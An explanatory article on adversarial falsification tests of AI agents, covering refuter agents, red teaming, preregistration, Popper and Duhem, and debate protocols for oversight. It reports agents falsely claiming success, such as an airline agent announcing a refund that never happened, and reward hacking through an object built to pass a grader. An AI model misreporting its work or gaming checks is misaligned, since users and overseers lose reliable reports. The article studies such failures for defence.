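# Adversarial falsification tests of AI agents: what it shows when a claim or an agent survives

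## What an adversarial falsification test is

In an adversarial falsification test, one party tries to find a case that shows a claim is false or an agent's behaviour is faulty. If that party finds no valid case within its budget of time, attempts or money, the claim or agent has survived. Scientists and programmers have long tested things in similar ways, but AI agents now fill most of the roles, often on both sides.

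A language model is a computer program that continues text, and so can answer a question or write code on request. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to run code or search the web. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the budget runs out. The loop lets an agent look for an error, whereas a model on its own could only give an opinion on whether there is one.

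### The parties and the procedure

Suppose an agent, the proposer, writes a program and reports that it is correct. A second agent, the refuter, receives the program and a description of the problem it should solve, and searches for an input that makes the program fail. The judge, here a script, checks that the problem allows this input, runs the program on it, and compares the output with that of a program known to be correct. If the output is wrong, the proposer's report is false. The harness consists of the judge, the instructions, the tools, the budget and the rules for the verdict.

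In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for programming contests. Their refuter, a model named ARBITER, is given the problem and the candidate program but neither the contest's hidden tests nor a correct solution. It can write and run its own code. At the end it submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it suspects a fault that an input could expose, a short script that prints that input. The judge runs the candidate program on the input and does not use the diagnosis.

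One of the programs had full marks on the official tests. The problem asked for a list of numbers obeying certain rules, such as "the smallest number in this stretch must be 5". The program used zero to mean "no rule about the smallest number here", but zero is also a legal smallest number. ARBITER found this conflict and submitted a 14-byte input that required a list of one number with a minimum of zero. The correct answer is a list containing 0, but the program printed −1, and the judge confirmed the failure.

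A person can be the judge instead of a script. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes an economist's version, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory, OpenAI's Codex attacked them, and Koren reviewed the objections by hand. Codex overturned three claims that Koren had at first believed. For one of them, a counterexample with two students and two courses showed that a property the proposer had asserted for every case held only on average. Codex also raised many false alarms, flagging standard conventions as errors and demanding unnecessary generality, so Koren treated each objection as "a lead, not a verdict". This was one worked example with one operator, and Koren presents the mathematics as unverified. It is good evidence that the procedure can catch errors, but it doesn't show how often it does.

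Other harnesses use a second AI agent as the judge but limit its discretion. In *Maestro* (2026), a system for developing machine-checked proofs, the judge may accept a refutation only if it comes with a compiled proof of the claim's exact negation or a compiled model in which the claim fails.

### Why cheap results call for cheap refutation

The case for using machines to refute claims starts with how machines have changed the supply of claims. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. Agent A was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and Agent B was told to find no such link. Both had to use defensible methods, but they could choose whom to include, what to adjust for and how to score depression.

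Both agents succeeded. Agent A reported a small association (p = 0.0006), and Agent B reported an estimate of practically zero (p = 0.855). Either analysis would look respectable to an editor who hadn't seen the other.

Human effort used to limit how many such analyses anyone could produce. With that limit gone, Koren argues, the bottleneck in machine-assisted theory is now trust rather than production. Fa and Culjak conclude that an agent that can easily generate analyses can just as easily generate attempts to refute them, so authors no longer have an excuse for not trying. Agent B's result is what someone trying to refute Agent A would have found, though it is harder to say whether it refutes the claim or only competes with it. Fa and Culjak also note that an agent that only reanalyses existing data cannot run the new experiment that would decide between two explanations.

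Programming is one such place. Deng and colleagues estimate that generating the text to check one program costs about half a cent with ARBITER, 29 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $1.13 with Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 found a valid breaking input for 81.5% of the faulty programs, Claude for 75.7% and ARBITER for 62.7%. In February 2025, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Can Language Models Falsify?* that the best agents at the time could break fewer than 9%. The two groups used different collections of programs, so these figures don't give a rate of improvement. Still, a refuter that almost never finds a breaking input is of little use however little it costs, and these three models found one for most of the faulty programs.

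### What can be under test

The tests described so far target a claim, but a test can also target an agent's behaviour or the verifier, the program that automatically scores whether an agent has completed a task.

An adversarial falsification test can target a claim. For example, *FALCA* (2026) is a system that answers difficult questions by searching the web, and its "Falsifier" agent tries to refute a candidate answer by looking for evidence that the answer violates the question's conditions.

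*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) tests a search agent's behaviour. An attacker feeds the agent fabricated documents, and a judge model decides whether they misled it.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives an example for a verifier. Its automatic grader passes a program that returns an object built to count as equal to anything, so a pass does not show that the program works.

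The target agent is the agent whose behaviour is being tested, and it need not have claimed anything. It might fail by leaking a password or copying a false answer from a planted page. A faulty verifier makes the tests that rely on it unreliable, so developers repeatedly attack and repair their verifiers in a process called hardening.

Attacks on behaviour have an older name, red teaming. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming*, the term comes from military strategy, where a "red" team challenged a defending force's plans. NIST, the US standards agency, officially defines it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The term is used more loosely than that. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the definition fuzzy and says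 testers usually learn what a model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, switching strategies, until it does it.

A falsification test of a target agent is red teaming with rules written down in advance. The rules specify what counts as a failure, who decides, and how long the attacker may try. Anyone who wants to claim that an agent survived needs these rules, but a red team can do without them if its only aim is to give the developers a list of things to fix.

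### Benchmarks, votes and reviews

Several other ways of checking AI work superficially resemble an adversarial falsification test. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who is searching for a failure and whether they change the search in response to what they find.

A fixed benchmark gives every program or agent the same questions, written beforehand, so nobody is searching for failures when the test runs. Deng and colleagues used 1,046 faulty programs, each of which had passed the standard tests of the website hosting it before a member of the site's community found an input that broke it.

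Another of ARBITER's cases shows why it helps to adapt a test along the way. The program solved a problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors, and again had passed all the official tests. ARBITER first compared its answers with those of a slow but simple solver on random inputs. When a batch of 2,000 turned up no wrong answers, ARBITER looked at speed instead and noticed a leftover loop whose number of steps grows with the square of the largest group of cows playing the same strategy. It then put all 200,000 cows in one group, and the program needed 40 billion steps and ran out of time. A fixed test could have included that input only if its author had foreseen that mistake.

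In a vote, several models answer the same question and the most common answer wins. Here too, nobody looks for a failure, and models that make the same mistake will outvote one that does not. Koren requires the check to come from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement".

Deng and colleagues compared how often different selection methods pick a correct program from pools of 64 candidates per problem. Random choice succeeds 66.2% of the time. A voting method, which picks the program whose outputs best match those of the others, succeeds 70.0% of the time. Choosing among the programs that ARBITER accepted after reviewing each one once raises the rate to 82.6%, close to the 86.3% that perfect selection would achieve. The comparison is rough because the voting figure comes from an earlier study with its own pools of programs, the methods used different amounts of computing, and ARBITER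 was specially trained for the task. Still, the gap between voting and ARBITER is wide enough that searching for flaws probably explains some of it.

An ordinary review comes closer. A reviewer does look for faults, and a good one follows up suspicions. But reviewers have many other things to do, and Fa and Culjak describe much of present-day peer review as a "plausibility filter": the reviewer asks whether the story hangs together, whether the methods are broadly acceptable, and whether the result is new. Agents A and B would both pass. Fa and Culjak would have authors submit their analysis in runnable form and reviewers set an agent on it to break the main claim. At that point the review has become a falsification test. (Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, is a near relative, though there the judge may have only the arguments to go on.)

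### Popper's asymmetry

Adversarial falsification tests rest on a point of logic whose classic statement is in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. No number of observations can prove a general claim such as "all swans are white", but a single counterexample, such as a black swan, can disprove it.

Sinha and colleagues write this out for machines. A claim has conditions H and a proposition P, and it holds if every input x that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

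H(x) ⟹ P(x), for every x.

A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. For a contest program, H means that the input respects the limits in the problem statement, and P means that the program gives the right answer. In one case, x* was only fourteen bytes long. In another case, ARBITER compared a program with a simple solver on 100,000 random inputs and found no mismatch, but these were a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. ARBITER also worked out the program's worst-case running time and rechecked the boundary cases before accepting the program.

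The asymmetry reverses for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* points out that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. So "this question has no answer" is a good target for a refuter, who needs to find only one answer, while "this question has an answer somewhere" is a poor target.

A refutation is also not quite as final as the logic suggests. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, granted that no disproof of a scientific theory is ever conclusive, since its defenders can always say that the results are unreliable or the conflict only apparent. Someone defending a vitamin D study has much more room to argue this way than someone defending a broken contest program.

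The larger gap is that Popper's logic, which explains what a failed test does to a claim, explains almost nothing about what a passed test does for it. On Popper's account, we have no reason to discard a theory for now if it passes, but passing does not make it true or even probable. Deng and colleagues say much the same of their own judge, noting that failing to find a breaking input "does not establish acceptance". That may be enough for a scientist who can always test again, but it is less help to someone who has to decide now whether to run the program.

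How much a survival shows depends on the test's severity, meaning how likely the test was to expose a flaw if there was one. In *CodeHacker* (2026), another system for attacking contest programs, the refuter wins if any one of a fixed number of trials breaks the program, so a program that survives has survived only that many trials by that refuter. Refuters also differ in strength. GPT-5.5 broke about four in five of the faulty programs that Deng and colleagues gave it, while the small model from which they built ARBITER, working without tools or extra training, broke about one in six, yet a program that survives either one gets the same verdict.

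## What makes a claim refutable, and what counts as a refutation

Even a strong refuter cannot refute a claim that no observation could contradict. A refutable claim has a scope (the cases it covers), a predicted observation in those cases, and an observation that would show it to be false. The proposer fixes all three before the test. Contest problems largely supply these parts already, but most of what agents report must be rewritten to include them.

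### Rewriting a vague claim

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database has no record of this. The message sounds precise, but anyone who wanted to defend it would have plenty of room. If the customer's bank shows no refund, perhaps refunds take a few days. If the old flight still appears in the app, perhaps the app is slow to refresh. A refutable version would be:

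> One minute after the conversation ends, the airline's database shows this customer's booking on the new flight and a refund of $686 to the card used to pay for it. The claim is false if either entry is missing or if the flight, amount or card is wrong.

Under the new wording, the refuter also checks the database instead of the conversation, which matters because agents often sound successful when they have failed. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failures. Language-model judges that read the agents' records there did little better than guessing. Given one successful and one failed run, the best judge would rank the successful one higher about 54% of the time.

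Models are also poor at identifying which claims a test could settle. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), every model tended to label criteria as checkable by a verifier when they needed judgment. The direction of this error was consistent, but its size is uncertain because the test covered only 73 criteria for a single credit agent, 24 of which needed judgment. The practical way to find out whether a check can settle a claim is to run it. For the airline claim, that could mean querying a recently changed booking and an unchanged one to see whether the results differ.

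Precise wording doesn't guarantee a real test either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds that automated checks of testability tend to look at surface form, such as whether a hypothesis is specific. An agent might claim that its new training method improves accuracy, then change the method, the dataset and a setting at once. If accuracy rises, the agent still hasn't tested the claim, because the new dataset or setting could have caused the rise.

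Sometimes critics rewrite the claim. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) follows one claim on AITRAP, a platform where language-model agents build on each other's entries in six problem areas and stake rewards on predictions about the network. On 19 October 2026 a participant predicted that most "bridges", or links between problem areas, would keep branching off from a single family of entries, as five of the nine existing bridges did. The claim did not define a bridge or membership of the family, or specify the data that would decide whether it was true.

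Other agents filed three challenges, and within three days the claim had gone through four versions. In the final version, an entry belongs to the family if its chain of parents leads back to a named root. The first full snapshot with at least 20 bridges decides the claim, which is false if fewer than half of those bridges come from the family. The snapshot arrived on 25 October, and only 9 of its 79 bridges (11.4%) came from the family, so the claimant declared the claim refuted and gave up the stake. Lei and Lei do not call this preregistration in the strong sense, because the definitions took shape after some of the data had come in. But the platform's public record shows that the final wording was in place 3.4 days before the deciding snapshot.

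### Committing to the falsifier first

The order matters because an experiment with a language model involves many choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen just before. The versions differed in model family, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher who chose a version after seeing the results could report any of these.

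Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model version, the full prompts, the outcome measure, the decision rule and the rule for discarding malformed answers, and that they disclose how many prompts they tried while preparing. In a falsification test, the same requirements apply to the refuter and the judge as well as to the agent under test.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for weaknesses in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. One agent first commits to a mechanism, meaning an account of why the target agent will fail and under what condition, and to a falsifier, meaning something the target agent might do that would show the account to be wrong. A second agent designs the test only after the first has committed to both. After the test has run in an isolated environment, a third agent compares the record with the original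 account and returns "confirmed", "falsified" or "inconclusive".

Without this rule, an agent could explain the target agent's failure afterwards by choosing whichever account fits, such as that the target misjudged who had authorised an action, lost track of the task after several steps, or was unlucky. That account would then seem to have passed a test even though it was never tested. Under the rule, a failure supports the account only if the stated mechanism produced it. For example, if the account was that the target never checks who owns something, and the record shows the target checking and failing anyway, then the target has a weakness but the account of it is false.

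One confirmation isn't enough to keep an account. Mao and colleagues require at least three, including one from a test in which the target actually failed, and they also require

(c + 1) / (n + 2) ≥ 0.6,

where c is the number of confirmations and n the number of conclusive results. An account with three confirmations and one falsification scores 4/6, or about 0.67, and stays. With a second falsification it scores 4/7, or about 0.57, and does not qualify. Inconclusive results don't enter the count at all.

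Mao and colleagues tested whether the accounts were useful by freezing them and using each to make a single attempt on tasks held out of the search. The attack success rate averaged 47.0% across 18 combinations of task set, model and coding agent. Removing the falsifier lowered it by 13.4 percentage points. The loss appeared on all three task sets and with both coding agents, and ranged from 5.4 to 23.0 points. This is good evidence that a committed falsifier produces accounts that carry over to new cases, though an account can help find failures even if it is not quite right about their cause.

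*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same discipline to an agent's own actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who had cancelled by message. In the paper's procedure, BlackSwan, the agent pauses before any action that would change something. It writes down what the action should achieve, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and ties each suspicion to a piece of the code it is about to run. It looks for evidence only after completing this list, using steps that change nothing.

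Oh and colleagues then varied the two factors separately. The agent looked either for ways the action could be wrong or for conditions the action needed, and it either wrote its points down before checking or formed them while checking. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld's 417 harder test tasks that the agent completed.

| What the agent looks for | Written down first | Formed while checking |
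|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Conditions the action needs | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Telling an agent to try to refute itself added only 0.1 points on its own, but 5.6 points when the agent wrote down its suspicions before looking for errors. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises and checks concerns in one step tends to raise only those it predicts will be easy to settle.

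With Qwen3.5-27B as the underlying model, the whole procedure completed 84.7% of the harder tasks, compared with 69.8% for the best competing method on the same model. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, the figures were 81.5% and 56.3%. However, on the three models that gained most, the checking cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running an agent without any checks.

### Refuted, survived or undecided

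A claim is refuted when the refuting observation occurs. It survives when the refuter runs tests that could have produced that observation and none does. Otherwise the verdict is undecided, for example because a page would not load, the evidence was indirect, or the budget ran out before the decisive test.

A search that finds no contradiction should usually be classified as "undecided". If the refuter of the airline claim can read only the conversation, it will find no contradiction whether or not the refund went through, so the result doesn't count as survival. If the refuter queries the database and finds both entries correct, the claim has survived.

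The Falsifier in *FALCA*, the web-search system, follows an even stricter rule. It must reject a candidate answer that breaks a firm condition of the question or answers a different question. It may return "survive" only if it finds direct support for the key conditions, and finding no contradiction is not enough. It returns "uncertain" if the evidence is incomplete or comes only from search snippets. If the candidate is that no answer exists, the Falsifier must search hard for a counterexample, and it may not return "survive" just because it finds no search results.

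In one case, the question described an Indian sportsperson, and the first candidate was Joseph G Abraham. His award and gold medal seemed to match, but the Falsifier found that he was born after Indian independence and had won the medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital city. Both facts violated conditions of the question. The Falsifier rejected Abraham and recommended searching for gold medallists born before independence, which led to the correct answer, Tulsidas Balaram.

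A harness also needs a rule for what happens after an undecided verdict. *FALCA* turns unresolved conditions into new searches. Oh and colleagues let the agent confirm, dismiss or defer each suspicion. If the agent confirms a suspicion, the action was wrong and must not go ahead. A deferred suspicion doesn't stop the action, because often only the action itself could settle it, as when the network might fail midway. That rule is reasonable for an agent that has to get something done, but it allows an action to go ahead with every suspicion deferred, and counting such an action as having survived would overstate the evidence.

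The opposite mistake is to treat missing support as a refutation. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 406 molecular biology claims on which expert databases had already taken a position. The model agreed with the database 60.3% of the time when given one abstract that experts had picked for the claim, and 52.2% of the time when given five abstracts from a search engine. In both set-ups it refuted too many claims because it took a lack of explicit support as evidence against them. An agent that kept searching and stored the facts for and against each claim in a separate file agreed with the two databases about 80% and 78% of the time.

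In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), if the budget runs out before the verifier can settle a criterion, the verifier marks it "unmet" and flags the missing evidence to distinguish it from a criterion that the evidence contradicts. For criteria containing words such as "all" or "none", a verdict of "met" requires evidence that covers the whole set.

Lei and Lei's claim broke the rule in one place. The claimant would have had to declare the claim refuted if no snapshot with 20 bridges had arrived by 25 November, even though a shortage of bridges would not have shown that the prediction was false. The deadline did give the claimant a reason not to stall.

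A system can also avoid mistakes by leaving most claims undecided. In the comparison by Ai and colleagues, OpenScholar, which answers questions from the scientific literature, declined to decide on 98% of the claims about atomic nuclei and 96% of those about planets, which made it of little use. A harness should therefore report its undecided cases alongside the other two verdicts.

AITRAP had the opposite gap, because it had no status for refuted claims. When the claimant tried to mark the failed claim REFUTED, the server rejected the request. The claimant had to post the refutation as an ordinary entry and mark the claim NOT_SUBMITTED, so anyone who later counts the platform's claims by status will miss this refutation. Lei and Lei argue that a refutation by a claim's own author deserves more weight than a reported success, because the author loses a stake by refuting it. That seems plausible,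 though they have only one case.

### How much a falsifier improves results

*FALCA* tests a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five sets of search questions. Adding the Falsifier without special training raised the average score from 51.8 to 55.5. More than half of the gain came from one set, WideSearch, where the score rose from 53.9 to 64.3. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, the score fell from 65.0 to 62.1. So an untrained falsifier probably helps a little on average but can lower scores on some tasks.

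Training made a bigger difference. When the researchers trained the searching agent to work with the Falsifier's reports, the average rose to 64.7. When they removed the Falsifier but kept the same model, training data and budget, the average dropped to 52.8. The agent seems to need both the Falsifier's objections and practice in acting on them.

The results were weaker in *UltraDiscovery* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In its simulated world, several objects can share one hidden "individual" and take turns, but agents first learn a theory that fits the early examples, in which every visible object acts independently at its own rate. An agent has a budget of 200 actions to discover the sharing, and *UltraDiscovery* scores it on 18 findings along the way.

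They gave five models one of three aids. In the falsification arm, the agent kept several rival accounts with their predictions and screened its next test by checking which accounts it could refute. In the self-critique arm, the agent periodically rewrote a summary of its best account and the open puzzles. In the evolution arm, it varied a pool of candidate mechanisms and kept those that best fitted past events.

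Falsification added 0.26 findings (interval −0.03 to 0.56) compared with agents that had no aid, self-critique added 0.23 (−0.08 to 0.55), and evolution added 0.18 (−0.10 to 0.50). All three intervals include zero, so none of the aids clearly helped, and falsification did not clearly beat the others. Falsification also needed about twenty times as many extra model calls as self-critique.

Falsification changed what the agents did. Without an aid, they made no interventions in the world in 18 of 39 episodes. With falsification, this fell to 5 of 39, while the other two aids left it nearly unchanged. But more testing did not bring many more discoveries. In the main experiment, when Li and colleagues gave the agents no hint about the hidden law, the agents rejected the theory's central assumption in their notes in 46.1% of episodes on average, but never proposed the hidden individual there.

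The difference from the other studies may be what the agent has to do after a refutation. When *FALCA* rejects one sportsperson, there are others to look up, and when BlackSwan stops a payment, the agent can correct the code. In *UltraDiscovery* the agent has to invent a concept it has never encountered. A refuter can show that the old theory is wrong without helping the agent find a new one.

### What to blame when a prediction fails

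Even a clear refuting observation leaves a question open. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, pointed out that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, the physicist also relies on other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are these auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted observation, then

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) ⟹ O.

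If O does not occur, at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem because the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge.

Duhem's example was an experiment on light by the French physicist Léon Foucault. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem argued that the fault might lie in some other assumption, such as how the particles interact with water.

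Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction can be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how, when Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury and predicted a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit.

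A test of an agent depends on auxiliary assumptions. If a contest program's output is marked wrong, the fault may lie in the program, the reference solution, or the script that compares their outputs. If the refund does not appear, the refuter may have queried an out-of-date copy of the database. A careless refuter may overlook these possibilities and treat every failed test as a refutation of the claim.

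Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each piece. Someone who runs a software harness is often closer to the watchmaker, because they can copy a run, replace one part and run it again.

The simplest way to check a test is to run it on a case with a known answer. Before judging the 79 bridges, Lei and Lei had to show that their script could correctly label the nine bridges from 20 October. The script failed because it compared the first eight characters of the root's identifier with full identifiers, which could never match. It therefore reported that none of the 79 bridges came from the family, when nine did. Without the control run, the verdict would have been the same, but it would have rested on a count produced by a bug.

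Li and colleagues used controls to check that their world did not cause the agents' failures. A scripted route collected the readings needed for the final prediction in 39 of the 200 budgeted actions, so the agents had enough actions to gather the evidence. A model given the complete record from that route in a single prompt still made no exact prediction, so access to evidence could not be the whole difficulty.

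*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. The test designers write a fixed sequence of later events that can be replayed on different versions of the work. They check that it succeeds with the intact work and fails with a damaged version. If it then fails on the work the agent left behind, the sequence itself is unlikely to be at fault.

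Researchers can also swap out one part of a run to find out why it failed. In *Unsatz* (2026), agents pay for experiments in simulated worlds and submit a program that must pass hidden tests. For each of 490 failed episodes, the researchers fitted the world's true structure to the experiments the agent had bought. The result passed the tests in 268 episodes (55%), so in those episodes the experiments were good enough and the agent's hypothesis was at fault. The same fit passed for only 61% of solved episodes, so a failed fit does not prove that the experiments were to blame.

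The researchers swapped experiments between agents for 197 failures in worlds that a GPT agent had solved. The GPT agent's structure passed the tests in 180 cases when fitted to the failing agent's experiments. The failing agent's structure passed in only 11 when fitted to the GPT agent's experiments, so better experiments would rarely have helped the failing agent pass in these worlds.

Mao and colleagues tested their accounts of why coding agents fail by removing the condition that each account named and replaying the same attacks. The attack success rate fell by an average of 36 points. If the condition had played no part, removing it should have made little difference. However, such a repair can block an attack for reasons unrelated to the account. Much more of the attack success also remained for two of the seven families of weakness.

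Controls and replays can rule out faults only in the parts they test. Lei and Lei note that their check on the nine bridges could catch a fault in the script but not a bad definition of the family. Anyone who blames an untested part should state that as a refutable claim too, as the astronomers did by predicting Neptune's position. Lei and Lei suspect that their prediction failed because AITRAP changed its rewards on 21 October, which may have encouraged bridges from many new places. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not use it to save the claim. To test it, someone would have to say in advance how the share of bridges should change when the rewards next change, and what share would refute the hypothesis.

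## Whether refuting is easier than proving

A precise claim and a committed falsifier make a refutation possible, but they don't guarantee that a false claim will be refuted. Anyone who trusts a claim because a refuter failed to break it is assuming three things:

1. If the claim is false, it contains a flaw that someone could locate.
2. The refuter can find that flaw.
3. The judge can check the flaw once the refuter has shown it.

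All three held for the contest program that ARBITER broke with 14 bytes. The judge didn't need to know how to solve the problem. Relying on a refuter is attractive mainly because this suggests that a weak judge could supervise agents much more capable than itself.

### Debate and the single disputed step

The best-known argument for this idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. In their game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be checked for each setting.

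"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where a human judge should go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow this one line of argument instead of listing everything that matters, such as beaches or the weather in February. An agent that abandons its line, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses. If both agents are strong, one line can represent the whole argument, because each agent would have attacked a different point if the other had been weaker there.

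Suppose a proposer claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. The proposer must split any disputed range in half and give a count for each half. The refuter then challenges one half, which narrows the dispute to that half.

| Disputed range | Claimed count | Proposer's split | Refuter challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
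| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The counts for the two halves must add up to the claimed total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. The judge checks the additions and then a single number. Here that number is 15, which is 3 × 5, so the proposer loses. For the numbers up to a billion, the same debate would take about 30 challenges. A long chain of reasoning works the same way if each step follows definitely from the last. The proposer states what holds halfway through, the refuter disputes one half, and they repeat this until the disagreement is about a single step.

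The debate makes the judge's work very easy but helps the refuter much less, because the refuter still has to count primes to know which half is wrong.

### What the PSPACE result says and assumes

Irving and colleagues made the judge's advantage precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class called P. If an agent supplies an answer x and H only has to check it, the class grows to NP. With a refuter who replies with an objection y, the proposer wins if

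∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which says that there is an answer x that the judge still accepts after every possible objection y. A simple falsification test has this form. Each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of replies may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE, and so is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

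The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later showed that the judge needs to look at only a few places in the debate, a number that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Optimal play is a very strong assumption. The formula covers every possible objection, while a real test covers only those the refuter thinks of within its budget. The theorem puts no limit on the agents' computing power. It also assumes the judge is a fixed algorithm that applies its rule without error, so the agents can't persuade it of something false. The judge must also be able to check the evidence, since two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies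 and did not expect practical training methods to reach all of PSPACE.

The experiment in "AI safety via debate" avoided most of these difficulties. Two agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a simple classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But unlike statements in an ordinary argument, the revealed pixels could not be false.

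### Flaws that nobody can locate

Any argument for a false claim must contain a false premise or an invalid step, because valid reasoning from true premises always leads to a true conclusion. This doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the flaw.

A refuter can know that an argument is false and still be unable to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit it to Barnes, who described it in 2020 after it had arisen naturally in experiments. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes and a proposer claims that x is prime. The proposer divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both agents know that this is false for some interval, because the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime without finding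 its factors. The refuter would have to factor x to say which interval, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that efficiently for such numbers. The refuter can only guess, will probably challenge an interval that has no factors, and will then lose.

This is consistent with the PSPACE theorem, in which the refuter has unlimited computing power and so could factor x. The refuter loses in this example because the rules require it to name the bad step. A judge could also reject the claim directly by running the Miller–Rabin test, but disputes about policy or a large body of code seldom have a separate test like that.

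Everyday arguments can also be hard to refute even when their conclusions are probably false. If an argument has 20 independent steps, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only about 36%, yet a refuter who objects to any one step will usually be wrong. It is also hard to point to a flaw when it lies in something the proposer left out.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one reply, which is to change the rules so that the honest side can win with limited computing power. The drawback, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that the proposer must write out in full an argument that a human could judge. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

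Prover–estimator debate, their own protocol, keeps the short debate but no longer asks the refuter to find the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. The refuter, called the estimator, gives probabilities for whether they are true. The proposer must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too low or too high, and the debate moves to that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment decides whether the remaining subclaim is true (z = 1) or false (z = 0), and the proposer receives

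a × (z − p),

where p is the refuter's probability and a is +1 if the proposer called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The refuter loses whatever the proposer gains. In earlier rounds, the proposer earns a reward for spotting inconsistencies between one round's probabilities and the next.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither agent can tell which. The refuter gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the overall claim a 0% chance, since it needs all ten to be true. The subclaim the proposer picks is probably true, so the refuter's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error is at most 0.01, so hiding it gains the proposer almost nothing.

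Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the refuter can counter a dishonest proposer on average with computing power comparable to the proposer's, as long as each round has only a few subclaims. However, honest proposers must use stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 100 if the proposer presents them all at once.

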